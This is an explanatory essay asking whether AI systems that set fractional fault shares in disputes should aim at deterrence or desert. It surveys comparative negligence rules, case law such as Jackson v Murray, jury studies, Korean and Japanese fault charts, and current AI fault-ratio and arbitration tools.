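# Should automated adjudicators assign blame by deterrent effect or by desert?

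## What an automated adjudicator decides, and on which criterion

An automated adjudicator is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that decides a dispute, or drafts the decision, including who was at fault and by how much. *AI Arbitration* (Gorer, 2026) describes one that the American Arbitration Association uses for construction disputes. It drafts an award, which a human arbitrator revises and signs. When several parties contributed to a loss, the decision is often a fractional verdict, which assigns each party a percentage of the fault, called its share. Most American states follow comparative negligence, a rule that reduces an injured person's compensation by that person's own share.

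Whoever specifies such a system has to choose whether to set the percentages to prevent future accidents or to match what each party deserves for its part in this one. The disagreement is much older than AI. In 1881 the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. argued that the moral vocabulary of tort law (the branch of private law that covers careless injury and similar wrongs) is misleading, and that the law is more about solving practical problems than about how a wrongdoer would fare "in the courts of heaven". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry, *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, describes much of the philosophy of tort in the past half century as an attempt to work out what role that vocabulary plays in tort law.

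### The running example

A speeding van hits a cyclist whose light had failed during the ride. The company operating the van had set a schedule that rewarded speed. The cyclist's loss is 100,000 units of currency. If nobody takes precautions, the chance of such a crash is 3 percent a year. Each party could have lowered that chance at some cost.

| Party | Precaution | Cost per year | Cut in the yearly chance of a crash | Expected loss avoided per year |
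|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Slowing down | 300 | 0.5 percentage points | 500 |
| Cyclist | A spare light | 50 | 0.2 percentage points | 200 |
| Operator | A slower schedule | 200 | 1 percentage point | 1,000 |

The last column multiplies each cut in the chance of a crash by the loss, so half a percentage point of 100,000 is 500. In every row the saving is larger than the cost. The example assumes that the effects add up, so all three precautions together reduce the chance from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. This is a simplification, since a light probably helps less in front of a slow van than a fast one. The figures are invented, and they are chances over a year, so they don't show whether a working light would have prevented this particular crash.

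### Cause, fault, blame, liability and payment

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart invented a sea captain who got drunk every night of a voyage and lost his ship with all aboard. Johnson retells the story in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* to show how many meanings the word "responsible" has. The captain was responsible for his passengers because of his job. He said winter storms were responsible for the wreck. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane, and a civil court held him responsible for the loss of life and property. "Fault" also has several meanings, and five ideas need to be distinguished.

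Causing a loss means contributing to it, and storms and broken lights can do that just as people can. In one of Johnson's examples, a driver who runs a stop sign because of a heart attack causes the collision but may deserve no blame for it.

A person is at fault when they take less care than the law requires. The required level, called the standard of care, is the care a reasonable person would have taken, whatever the actual person was capable of. In the leading case, a farmer was warned that his hayrick might spontaneously catch fire. He tried to reduce the risk but increased it, and the fire spread to a neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that he had acted to the best of his abilities but still held him liable. Economists interpret the standard more precisely, calling a precaution reasonable when it costs less than the injury it can be expected to prevent. On that interpretation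 the cyclist was also at fault, because the precaution would have cost 50 and the expected injury it would have prevented was 200.

Deserving blame takes more than being legally at fault. On Johnson's account, a person is typically blameworthy if they could understand and control their behaviour, did something they were not supposed to do, and thereby caused harm. According to an earlier version (2003) of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's tort entry, *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, a person can blamelessly fall short of the reasonable standard and still be legally at fault. That may be true of the cyclist, but it is probably not true of a driver who knew the van was over the limit.

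Liability is the legal obligation to compensate. It usually follows from fault, though not always in proportion to it, and people who blast with dynamite can be liable without any fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a loss of 100,000 in which the victim is 1 percent at fault, one defendant 1 percent and another 98 percent. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full compensation from any one defendant at fault, so the defendant with the 1 percent share may have to pay 99,000.

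Who pays is a separate question from who is liable. Insurers routinely pay what liable people owe, and third-party insurance is compulsory in some areas, such as driving. A driver with no insurance or savings may be liable for a large sum and pay none of it.

A share of fault can be a claim about causation, carelessness, blame or who should pay. Edelman (2007), in *What Are We Comparing in Comparative Negligence?*, notes that lawyers describe what juries divide as "responsibility", "fault" or "causation" as well as "negligence", and that juries get no guidance on how to divide it. If the van driver's percentage is a claim about causation, it means that speeding contributed that much of the crash. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, warns against this reading because nobody can split an indivisible injury by cause. Edelman suggests instead estimating how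 much the speeding raised the expected damage and using that proportion. If the percentage is a claim about carelessness, it measures how far the driver fell below the standard of care. It could also measure blame. Edelman suspects that jurors sometimes start with the payout they want and work backwards to the percentages that will produce it, in which case the percentages reflect the jurors' view of who should pay.

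Researchers have to define blame before they can measure it. Nguyen and colleagues, who asked 199 mock jurors in the United States to allocate fault for harms involving AI, use "blame" and "legally relevant fault" to mean the same thing. They trained participants to identify it by asking whether the party lacked care, whether the harm would have happened without that party's conduct, and whether the harm was foreseeable. These tests help a juror decide whether a party has any fault, but the juror still needs a criterion for deciding how large that party's share should be.

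### Deterrence, desert and corrective justice

Under the deterrence criterion, an adjudicator sets each share to minimise the total of future harm and the cost of precautions. The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008) gives the standard statement of this goal, which is to minimise *x* + *y* + *p*(*x*, *y*)*h*, where *x* is the injurer's spending on care, *y* is the victim's, and *p*(*x*, *y*) is the probability of an accident that does harm *h*. In the van case, with the operator's spending added, the total is 3,000 a year if nobody takes precautions. If all three do, it is 550 in precautions plus 1,300 in expected loss, or 1,850, and no other combination gives a lower total. Because the criterion counts the cost of precautions, it does not favour every measure that improves safety. A speed limit of five miles an hour would prevent many crashes, but it would also spoil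 food and delay ambulances. Economists treat past injuries as sunk costs, so the 100,000 that the cyclist has already lost counts only as evidence of how much harm the next crash would do.

Shavell also argues that compensation cannot be the main purpose of liability. By several estimates, administering the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Insurance compensates people far more cheaply. He concludes that if nobody needed an incentive to take care, it would be best to drop liability and rely on insurance.

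The desert criterion sets each party's share to match how blameworthy its conduct was. Philosophers usually divide a claim of desert into three parts, as in the formula "S deserves M in virtue of B" from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert*. Here S is one of the parties, M is a share of the loss, and B is a fact about what that party did, such as knowingly driving too fast. Most theorists hold that B must lie in the past or present. A few, including Fred Feldman and David Schmidtz, allow some claims of desert to rest on future performance, but critics reply that something that hasn't happened yet can't be a fact about the person now. Theorists also disagree over whether effort or performance should count, which would matter for a cyclist who tested the light before setting out but still ended up riding without one.

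Corrective justice is the view that liability repairs a wrong between two particular parties, whatever its effect on others. Aristotle originally stated it in Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. The judge looks at the injury and treats the parties as equals, whether a good man has defrauded a bad one or the reverse, then takes from the one who gained to restore the one who lost. In the most influential modern version, people have a duty to repair the wrongful losses that their conduct causes. Corrective justice differs from desert because a loss can be wrongful in this sense without anybody being morally to blame. The farmer with the hayrick owed his neighbour repair even if he deserved no reproach.

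Defenders of corrective justice accept that liability deters people. They object, most sharply in the work of the legal theorist Ernest Weinrib, that the economic account gives one reason why the defendant should pay somebody and another why the plaintiff should receive something from somebody, but never explains why this defendant owes this plaintiff. Economists answer that pairing the two is practical, since a person with money at stake has a reason to bring unsafe conduct to court. Corrective justice is also incomplete as a criterion for an automated adjudicator, because a duty to repair does not by itself determine each party's share of the loss. Aristotle's judge evens out one inequality between two parties, whereas in the van case two parties may owe repair to a third who also contributed to the loss.

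Deterrence is a forward-looking reason for assigning a share of blame, while desert and corrective justice are backward-looking reasons. The word "blame" alone does not show which kind of reason is meant. Johnson reports that some philosophers regard holding people responsible as a way of pressing them to behave well, which makes blame itself an instrument of deterrence. Johnson objects that this view leaves out the sense that being human involves carrying the weight of responsibility for one's actions.

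Most disputes over fault are civil cases about compensation. The injured person, not the state, brings a tort claim and has to show only that it is more probably true than not. The usual remedy is money paid to the plaintiff, and the vast majority of cases settle before trial. Ideas of desert from the theory of punishment therefore transfer badly. According to the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, most theorists think the principle that the blameworthy deserve to suffer suits criminal law but fits tort poorly, partly because a third party can pay the compensation someone owes but can't serve their prison sentence. A desert criterion for civil cases has to determine how to divide a loss, not how much anyone should suffer.

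### Why automation sharpens the question

An automated adjudicator could decide thousands of collisions between vans and cyclists by a single method. Human judges vary a good deal even on points of law. In an experiment about a car accident, they chose the legally correct state's law 52 percent of the time, whereas *Silicon Formalism* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 did so in every run. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) consider what happens when one algorithm makes all the decisions in a domain. They think greater consistency is certainly achievable, and they doubt the common objection that a single algorithm raises the risk of the same people being excluded everywhere. When the decisions are about fault, a single algorithm also applies the same criterion in every case. A jury's odd interpretation of a percentage affects one cyclist, but the same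 interpretation in a widely used system affects every cyclist whose case it decides, and insurers and fleet operators can learn it and plan around it.

Software also needs an objective. Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Roles for Computing in Social Change* that vague legal standards, such as "the best interests of the child", leave room for the facts of a case and let legislators agree on wording when they cannot agree on a plan. A computational model, by contrast, requires explicit choices of inputs and goals. They warn about "risk assessment" tools for people awaiting trial, which often predict whether someone will miss a court date. That may happen because the person had no bus to take, while a bail hearing is meant to address flight and violence. In the same way, a system could produce a number labelled "fault" that measures something else. Developers who write the objective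 down have to pick one, but those who train on past awards, as the American Arbitration Association has done, can avoid picking, and the system then learns whatever mixture of aims the earlier arbitrators had.

Verdicts can also change the conduct they are about. Computer scientists call a prediction performative when making it alters the thing predicted, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of credit scoring, where customers rearrange their finances to suit the model. An operator who learned that schedules raise its share of the blame might slow the schedules down or stop recording them. *Performative Prediction* (2023) distinguishes learning, in which a model fits the patterns it finds, from steering, in which its predictions change people's behaviour. A system that copies past verdicts is designed to learn, whereas one built on the deterrence criterion would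 be designed to steer.

A judge seldom finds out whether a verdict made van drivers slow down. A system with access to later accident records could in principle estimate that effect and adjust. *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024) draws a similar contrast in government between automating officials' tasks and optimising policy, where AI would run large experiments in real time towards goals that people set. Simulation might also help estimate deterrence. In *Law in Silico* (2025), Wang, Chen and colleagues gave language models the profiles of 10,000 imaginary people, placed these people in situations that invited a crime, and varied the punishment they expected across six levels of severity. Simulated crime fell steadily as the expected punishment grew. However, the offences were theft, assault and the sex trade, which are very different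 from careless driving, and the simulated crime rates could be badly wrong. With no punishment mentioned, one of the two models put the assault rate in one developed country at 12 percent, when the real figure was 0.26 percent.

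## What existing law means by a percentage of fault

Present law limits an automated adjudicator's choice between deterrence and desert. Legislatures and courts have set out, usually in exact terms, how a share of fault affects an award, but they have been much vaguer about how to determine that share.

### From a share of fault to an award

Under the older rule of contributory negligence, an injured person who was at fault to any degree recovered nothing, so the cyclist would have lost a claim for 100,000 over a spare light costing 50. Parliament ended that rule in Britain with the *Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945*. British lawyers still call a claimant's carelessness "contributory negligence", but it now only reduces the award. Most American states followed from the late 1960s onwards. Best and Donohue (2012) counted four states and the District of Columbia that still had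 the old rule in *Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes*.

Pure comparative negligence has no cut-off, so a person who is 90 percent at fault still recovers 10 percent of the loss. Most states have added a bar, which denies recovery once the claimant's fault reaches a set level. Under a 50 percent bar, a claimant who is exactly 50 percent at fault recovers nothing, while under a 51 percent bar the same claimant recovers half. Best and Donohue call these rules the "49 percent form" and the "50 percent form", after the highest share of fault that still allows recovery, so anyone specifying a system should check which convention a document follows.

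The table shows what the cyclist would collect on a loss of 100,000. In the last two rows, the driver and the operator split the remaining fault equally, and the driver has no savings or insurance. The driver is also assumed to be self-employed, because an employer is usually liable for an employee's negligence.

| Rule | Cyclist 30 percent at fault | Cyclist 49 percent at fault | Cyclist 51 percent at fault |
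|---|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pure comparative negligence | 70,000 | 51,000 | 49,000 |
| 50 percent bar | 70,000 | 51,000 | 0 |
| 51 percent bar | 70,000 | 51,000 | 0 |
| Pure, with several liability | 35,000 | 25,500 | 24,500 |
| Pure, with joint and several liability | 70,000 | 51,000 | 49,000 |

Raising the cyclist's share of fault from 49 to 51 percent costs the cyclist 2,000 under the pure rule and 51,000 under either bar. The two bars differ only around 50 percent, but many verdicts fall there. In Best and Donohue's data, about a fifth of the jury findings in states with a 51 percent bar were exactly 50 percent. Each of those claimants would have recovered nothing under a 50 percent bar.

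Software can also produce figures that juries rarely do, such as 50.4 percent. Indiana bars a claimant whose share is "greater than fifty percent", so 50.4 would end the claim there. Liskow's *Louisiana's New Comparative Fault Law* (2026) reports that Louisiana gave up the pure rule for incidents from 1 January 2026. According to Stephen Babcock's *Louisiana Car Accident Laws 2025*, the new rule reduces the award for any share below 51 percent and bars it at 51 or above. On that wording, a cyclist at 50.4 percent would collect 49,600. Whoever specifies the system therefore has to choose a rounding rule before the system is used.

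A bar on recovery must also specify whose fault the claimant's is compared with. Minnesota's statute allows recovery if the claimant's fault was not greater than that of "the person against whom recovery is sought". Suppose the cyclist is 40 percent at fault and the driver and operator 30 percent each. Read literally, Minnesota's wording would defeat the cyclist's claims against both, since 40 is more than 30. ALEC's *Comparative Fault Act*, a model bill from an American advocacy group, compares the claimant's share with everyone else's combined, so the cyclist would be entitled to 60,000.

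Two states have more unusual rules. Michigan applies the pure rule to economic losses and a 51 percent bar to the rest. If the cyclist's loss were 60,000 in medical bills and lost wages and 40,000 in pain and suffering, a cyclist found 51 percent at fault would recover 29,400. South Dakota allows recovery only when the claimant's negligence was "slight" compared with the defendant's, and its statute doesn't set a percentage for "slight".

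The last two rows of the table concern defendants who can't pay. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the cyclist bears the loss when the driver has no money. Arizona combines several liability with pure comparative negligence, according to FindLaw's *Comparative Negligence in Arizona*. Under joint and several liability, the operator has to cover the driver's share and may then try to recover it from the driver. The claimant cannot collect twice. *A Critique of the Restatement (Third), Apportionment* (2000) explains that in Pennsylvania, a plaintiff paid in full by one wrongdoer could not pursue the others. Some states instead reallocate a missing party's share among the remaining parties.

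These rules affect how much an error in the percentages costs and who pays for it. Suppose an adjudicator wrongly moves ten points of fault from the operator to the driver, who has no money. Under several liability, the cyclist loses 10,000. Under joint and several liability, the cyclist loses nothing, and the operator gains only a larger claim that the driver can't pay.

### The factors that go into a share

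Under the 1945 Act, a court reduces the damages to the extent it "thinks just and equitable having regard to the claimant's share in the responsibility". This means responsibility for the damage, not for the accident, so a cyclist without a helmet may share responsibility for a head injury despite having done nothing to cause the crash. The Act defines "court" to include an arbitrator, so the same test applies in an arbitration where software drafts the award. The court must also record what the damages would have been without the reduction, so a reader can see how much the claimant's fault cost.

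The Act does not define responsibility, but judges have. In a 1953 case about two miners, Lord Reid held that a court must consider how blameworthy each party was and, separately, how important each party's acts were in causing the damage. The miners' employer had ordered them to bring down an unsafe roof before anyone worked under it. The miners gave up, and one of them went to work under the roof and died when it collapsed. The trial judge reduced the damages by 50 percent. The House of Lords raised the reduction to 80 percent because the dead man's conduct had contributed much more immediately to the accident than anything his colleague did.

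American law uses a similar pair of factors. Under the Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model statute for states, whoever sets the percentages considers the nature of each party's conduct and the extent of the causal relation between that conduct and the damages. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 4.22.015 "Fault" defined* contains the same two factors. The apportionment volume of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's *Torts* (2000), was written after nearly every state had adopted comparative liability. Section 8 lists the nature of the person's risk-creating conduct, including any awareness of the risk, indifference to it or intent to harm, and the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm.

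Both British and American law therefore mix culpability with causal strength. Canadian provinces instead apportion liability by relative blameworthiness, which their courts assess by how far each party departed from the standard of care. UBC Wiki's *Torts/Apportionment of liability* notes that the relative causal strength of the parties' acts is not the test there.

None of these texts specifies how to combine the two factors, and the choice of method can change the result substantially. Suppose an adjudicator considers only the driver and the cyclist, judges the driver four times as blameworthy, and finds their conduct equally important as a cause. The cyclist then has 20 percent of the blame and 50 percent of the causation. Averaging the two gives the cyclist a 35 percent share. Multiplying each party's two scores and rescaling the results to total 100 gives 20 percent. The difference is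 worth 15,000 to the cyclist.

A single fact can also belong under both headings. Scottish appeal judges counted the danger of a moving car towards the driver's causal contribution, while Lord Reed in the Supreme Court counted it towards blameworthiness. He added that the heading should make no difference to the result. A judge who forms one overall impression can easily follow this, but a system that scores the two factors separately could count the car's danger twice.

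None of the factors refers to deterrence. The closest is the danger of the conduct, which is also relevant to preventing future crashes. An adjudicator using the deterrence criterion would need to know how burdensome slowing down is and how drivers respond to verdicts, and these texts require neither kind of information. "Just and equitable" is loose enough that a British judge might take future accidents into account, but the Act ties the phrase to responsibility for damage that has already happened.

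Deterrence comes up more readily when people argue about which rule a state should adopt. Best and Donohue argue that a bar undermines both compensation and deterrence, since a defendant who was partly to blame may pay nothing. Other reformers have appealed to justice. California's Supreme Court cited "logic, practical experience, and fundamental justice" when it abandoned contributory negligence in 1975 (extract in Open Casebook's *Class 21*). ALEC defends its bar on grounds of desert, saying that only "deserving plaintiffs" should receive compensation.

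Politics probably explains states' choice between the pure rule and a bar better than deterrence or desert does. Arthur Best (2007), in *Impediments to Reasonable Tort Reform*, found that almost all scholars favoured the pure rule while most states chose a bar. Between 1969 and 1984, courts introduced comparative negligence in eleven states and chose the pure rule in ten. Legislatures introduced it in twenty-six and chose a bar or another modified form in twenty-two. Best and Donohue attribute much of the difference to lobbying by insurers. A system that applies a state's bar is therefore carrying out a political compromise, whatever criterion it uses to set the shares of fault.

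### How judges choose a figure

In *Jackson v Murray*, which reached the UK Supreme Court in 2015, three courts in turn assigned three different percentages of fault on the same facts. A 13-year-old girl got off a school minibus on an unlit Scottish road at dusk, passed behind it and ran into the path of an oncoming car. The driver had seen the bus but carried on at about 50 miles an hour, when a reasonable speed would have been 30 to 40. Once she appeared, he had no time to react. She needed another 1.12 seconds to get past the line of the car, and she would have had that time if he had been driving at a reasonable speed.

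The trial judge called her conduct "reckless folly" and put her share at 90 percent. The first appeal court reduced it to 70. It considered her careless but not reckless, and thought the trial judge had given too little weight to her age, the difficulty of judging a car's speed by its headlights, and the driver's own conduct. The Supreme Court reduced her share again, to 50, by three votes to two. The majority reasoned that the accident had depended on both her crossing and his speed, and that he was at least as blameworthy as she was. On a loss of 100,000, the three courts would have awarded her 10,000, 30,000 and 50,000.

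By that stage nobody disputed the trial judge's findings of fact, and all five Supreme Court judges agreed on the law. The two dissenters thought the appeal court had been entitled to choose 70 percent. Better evidence or a clearer statute might not have resolved the judges' disagreement, because it was about how much weight to give to facts they all accepted.

Lord Reed, who wrote for the majority, held that no court can reach an apportionment that is "demonstrably correct". This was partly because nobody can measure the factors precisely. More fundamentally, he thought, "fault" has a different meaning for each party. The driver had breached a duty he owed to somebody else, whereas the girl had failed to look after herself, so the court "is not comparing like with like". The objection applies equally to the van case, because the cyclist's missing light mainly endangered the cyclist, while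 the van's speed endangered everyone else on the road.

On his account, several answers can therefore be legitimate. An appeal court should step in only if there is an identifiable error or the figure falls outside the range of reasonable disagreement. In practice, appeal judges have mostly intervened when they disagreed about which party was more responsible or whether both were equally responsible. Lady Hale explained why in an earlier judgment. Cutting a party's share from 60 percent to 40 reverses the finding about who was mainly to blame, whereas an equal cut from 40 to 20 does not.

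An auditor could also use this test. If a system gives 45 percent where a judge gave 50, the auditor can conclude very little from the gap, and a score for accuracy to the nearest point would mostly measure agreement with one judge's taste. If the system gives 70 where several judges gave around 30, something has probably gone wrong.

Earlier cases narrow the range a little. A court put a ten-year-old's share at 20 percent when the driver who hit her was going at a suitable speed but wasn't paying attention. A woman walking down the middle of a well-lit road got 40 percent when the driver had been drinking. A pedestrian who stepped straight in front of a car travelling at a reasonable speed got 70 percent. Courts tend to place more responsibility on drivers because a car can do far more damage to a person than a person can do to a car, a difference Lady Hale called the "destructive disparity".

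Reported appeals are unusual cases, but Goudkamp and Nolan's *Contributory Negligence in the Twenty-First Century* (2016) covers trial decisions. It examines 368 claims from England and Wales, decided between 2000 and 2014, in which the defendant had blamed the claimant. The defence succeeded in 221 of them (60 percent), and the average reduction in damages was 40.5 percent. Judges most often chose 50 percent (43 times), followed by a quarter and a third (27 times each). Twelve round figures account for 208 of the 221 reductions, so if software uses these decisions to arrive at a figure of 37 percent, that figure is more precise than the decisions it is based on.

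The average reduction in damages also varied by setting, from 31 percent when employees sued their employers to 42 percent after road accidents and 51 percent in claims against the occupiers of premises. Goudkamp and Nolan think courts are especially sympathetic to employees, and suggest that many people injured on somebody else's premises had behaved foolishly. The figures aren't enough to confirm either explanation, because each reduction depends on how badly both sides behaved. Careless employers would lower the average reduction just as sympathetic judges would.

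Their sample is also a little skewed. The average reduction was 35 percent in cases where they had the judgment itself, but 46 percent where they knew of the decision only from an appeal or a law reporter's summary, perhaps because people are more likely to appeal against large reductions. A developer who trains a system on the decisions that are easiest to find may reproduce the same skew.

### How juries respond to a bar

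In most states, American juries know what legal effect their percentages will have when they set them. Best and Donohue compared jury findings from 2001 and 2005, 388 from states with the pure rule and 435 from states with a 51 percent bar.

| Claimant's share of fault | Findings under the pure rule | Findings under a 51 percent bar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 39 percent | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| 40 to 49 percent | 12.1% | 19.5% |
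| Exactly 50 percent | 16.0% | 20.9% |
| 51 to 100 percent | 21.9% | 7.6% |

After adjusting for the type of claim, the parties and the state's population, they estimated that a bar reduces the probability of a finding above 50 percent by 21.5 percentage points. They conclude that jurors lower their findings so that claimants don't leave with nothing.

Part of this has an innocent explanation. People who know they were mostly to blame have little reason to sue in a state with a bar, so fewer such cases reach a jury, and every other category makes up a larger share of the total. But that effect alone can't produce the pattern in the table. If those cases had dropped out and the rest had kept their proportions from the pure rule, about 14 percent of findings would fall between 40 and 49 percent fault, and about 59 percent would fall below 40. The actual figures are 19.5 and 52 percent, so the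 excess is just under the bar, where a sympathetic juror would put it.

Wisconsin forbids judges to tell jurors about its bar on recovery, yet only one of 28 findings there put the claimant's fault above 50 percent. Best and Donohue suspect that jurors knew the rule anyway, though 28 cases are too few to be sure. Leibman, Bennett and Fetter, in *The Effect of Lifting the Blindfold from Civil Juries*, tested the effect of telling mock jurors about a bar. Best and Donohue describe the results as weak evidence that informed jurors lower the claimant's percentage, and add that these jurors also tended to award smaller damages, which roughly cancelled the claimant's gain. In real verdicts, however, Best and Donohue found no significant difference in damages between states with a bar and states without one. They tentatively suggest that a bar, which insurers lobbied for, may favour claimants once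 a case gets to a jury.

This is some of the best evidence for Edelman's suspicion that jurors work backwards from the payout. In a state with a bar, a jury that finds 50 percent fault may have considered the parties equally at fault, or it may have thought the claimant somewhat worse and not wanted to leave them with nothing. The recorded number is the same in both cases, so a system trained on such verdicts can't distinguish them.

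### Fixed reductions and fault charts

Judges have sometimes given up weighing fault case by case. In the seat-belt case *Froom v Butcher*, Lord Denning decided that inquiring into how negligent the driver had been and how excusable it was to leave the belt off would be expensive and "hotly disputed". He proposed fixed reductions in damages that would be fair in the great majority of cases. e-lawresources' *Froom v Butcher [1976] 1 QB 286* reproduces the passage. The reduction is 25 percent if a belt would have prevented the injury altogether, 15 percent if it would have made the injury a good deal less severe, and zero if it would have made no difference. The trial judge in the National Archives' *Pearson v Anwar*, which reached the Court of Appeal in 2015, still started from these categories.

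The scheme is easy to automate because the only question left to decide in each case is about causation. Blameworthiness still counts, but Lord Denning settled it once for everybody by assuming that the negligent driver "must bear by far the greater share", so someone who forgot the belt and someone who refused to wear it get the same reduction.

Insurers in South Korea use fixed starting points on a far larger scale. The General Insurance Association of Korea publishes standards that give a base ratio of fault for each type of accident, which insurers adjust for the circumstances. In 2022, 511,470 of the country's 2,797,794 car-to-car accidents covered by motor insurance, or 18.3 percent, involved fault on both sides, according to Asia Economy's *Car-to-Car Accident Fault Negotiation Results Can Be Checked via Text Message*.

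One entry covers a driver who makes an unprotected left turn while through traffic has a green light and collides with a car going straight. Asia Economy's *Fault Ratio for Unprotected Left Turns Increased... Automobile Accident Fault Standards Revised* reports that the association raised the turning driver's base share of fault from 80 to 90 percent. If each driver has lost 100,000, the other driver's claim now starts at 90,000 instead of 80,000, and the turning driver's starts at 10,000 instead of 20,000. The insurers then look for circumstances that justify an adjustment. In some cases these raise the turning driver's share to 100 percent, so the other driver collects the full 100,000 and the turning driver gets nothing.

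The association has also published 38 provisional ratios for collisions between cars and electric scooters or similar devices. Oh gives several of them in *Scooter Crossing Crosswalk on Red Light, One-Sided Fault in Car Accident*. A rider who crosses on a red pedestrian signal and hits a car with a green light bears all the fault. A rider who suddenly enters the road from the pavement bears 70 percent. When a car and a scooter enter a junction from different roads and both have run a red light, the driver bears 70 percent and the rider 30. Since both broke the same rule, the difference presumably reflects the greater danger of a car, much as it does in the British cases.

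Japanese courts and insurers use charts of the same kind, which judges of the Tokyo District Court compiled from decided cases. Each entry gives a base ratio for a type of collision and a list of factors, such as speeding, that add or subtract points. Under Japan's compulsory motor insurance, however, insurers reduce an injured person's payment for fault only if that person was grossly negligent, according to MLIT's *Outline of CALI (Mutual Insurance) System*. A cyclist's ordinary carelessness therefore does not reduce the payment, up to the policy limits of 1.2 million yen for an injury and 30 million for a death.

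Charts make outcomes more predictable, but disputes are still common. Korean drivers or their insurers took 11.3 percent of shared-fault cases to the dispute committee in 2018 and 23.7 percent, or roughly 121,000 cases, in 2022. The insurance institute that reported the rise blames some of the unnecessary applications on poor explanation of the results. The charts also rely on whatever the courts meant by fault. The association consulted traffic experts as well as lawyers, but it raised the left-turn ratio to match recent judgments. The report of the change gives no estimate of how many left-turn collisions the new ratio might prevent.

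## Which criterion present AI systems apply

Korean insurers have begun using AI to produce fault ratios, and researchers have built models that estimate fault from video. The developers promise speed, consistency or accuracy, but none states whether the ratios should deter accidents or match what the parties deserve. An auditor can largely infer which criterion a system applies from its instructions, its training labels (the answers it learned to reproduce) and how its ratios change when the facts of a case change.

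It helps to check a system's instructions, labels and behaviour, because any one of them can mislead. An instruction to divide fault "fairly" could fit either criterion. The labels may come from people with different ideas of fault. The system's behaviour shows which facts change the percentages of fault it assigns, but not always why.

### Fault-ratio tools at Korean insurers

KB Insurance introduced a generative AI tool for assessing fault ratios in September 2025. Its employees used to search the industry's standard guidelines by hand for the entry that fitted each accident. Now they enter an accident's details and the tool recommends a ratio, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KB Insurance Introduces Generative AI-Based "Automobile Accident Fault Ratio" Assessment Service*. The ratio still comes from standard guidelines, according to the same newspaper's *AI Takes Over Medical Reviews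 and Fault Ratio Assessments*.

The tool therefore applies whichever criterion the guidelines contain. When the insurance association raised the base share for unprotected left turns, a tool like this would have had to recommend the new figure without analysing accidents any differently. An auditor should test separately whether the tool picks the right entry and whether that entry has the right number. The tool can only apply the guidelines more consistently, though KB Insurance expects it to make compensation more objective.

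DB Insurance launched a system in June 2026 that customers use directly. After reporting an accident, a customer receives a link, uploads dashcam footage and describes what happened, and the system returns a finding on fault. It handles only collisions between vehicles so far, though the company plans to extend it (The Asia Business Daily, *DB Insurance Launches "AI Fault Determination System Using Black Box Footage"*). By September it was giving customers a fault ratio within five seconds (Seoul Shinmun, *사번 받은 AI 신입 “5초 만에 과실 산정, 10분 내 보험금 지급했어요”*, 2026).

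When DB Insurance announced the system, it did not explain what its employees do with the ratio or which standard the ratio is based on. The most likely source is the industry's fault charts, since Korean insurers already use them in negotiations, but an auditor would need to confirm that. An auditor should also ask whether the other driver can submit anything, because the footage and the description both come from DB's customer.

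The association that publishes the charts may soon have its own system. In August 2026 it was taking bids for software to analyse fault ratios, according to *車사고 과실비율·보험 광고 AI가 심의한다…손보협회, 분석 시스템 구축* (박, 2026). If its tool and the insurers' tools all use the same charts, insurers will probably disagree less often, and their disagreements are one way people discover badly chosen numbers.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator

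The American Arbitration Association offers its AI Arbitrator only for two-party commercial and construction cases that need only documents, and both parties must agree to use it (*AI Arbitrator*). The system has no chart that supplies a number. Each party submits a position statement, evidence and legal authorities. The system summarises these, and the parties check and correct the summaries. It then produces an account of the whole case with a timeline, on which the parties can comment. After that, it works only with the human arbitrator, who edits its summary of the key issues, comments on its analysis of them, and revises its draft award before issuing the final one. The parties never see the analysis or the draft.

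Outsiders may still have few awards from which to infer which criterion the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator applies. It had issued none as of March 2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The association advertises cases that finish 20 to 25 percent faster, but its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave the same figure in October 2025 as a result of early testing, so the figure may not come from actual awards.

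To train the system, the association used more than 1,500 construction awards, added examples that experts had labelled, and wrote a library of legal prompts, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution*. The experts may have corrected the original arbitrators' views of fault or added their own, and the prompts may favour some factors over others. An auditor should therefore ask for the prompts and for the instructions the experts received.

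Comparing the drafts with the final awards would also help. If the human arbitrators regularly reduced the liability the drafts assigned to parties who had acted in good faith, the drafts would be giving blameworthiness less weight than the arbitrators do. Outsiders can't make that comparison, but they may be able to use the association's Resolution Simulator, which predicts an outcome from one party's submission. Quinn Emanuel says it uses the same analytical reasoning as the AI Arbitrator. An auditor could submit an invented dispute twice, changing one fact, and compare the results.

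### Who labelled the research models' data

Academic researchers disclose more about their labels. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *AITP*, built a model that takes a video and identifies the party mainly responsible for the accident. The model first determines whether an accident happened, then what type it was, when and where it occurred, what caused it and how the parties could have avoided it. It then allocates responsibility using traffic regulations from a database.

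Their dataset, DecaTARA, contains 67,941 videos, 6,254 of which have responsibility labels. Three trained annotators labelled each of these independently and settled disagreements by discussing them with certified traffic safety specialists. The labels are categories rather than percentages. A party with more than 70 percent of the fault has "main responsibility", while a share of roughly 50 to 60 percent counts as equal responsibility. A split of 65 to 35 fits neither category. The model also can't learn from these labels to distinguish 71 percent of the fault from 99 percent, a difference of 28,000 on a loss of 100,000.

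Zhou and Zhang say the cut-offs are consistent with official standards for determining fault, but the work they cite is a study of how people divide blame between human drivers and automated cars. An auditor should trace any cut-off to its source, because public judgments of blame and official standards may reflect different criteria.

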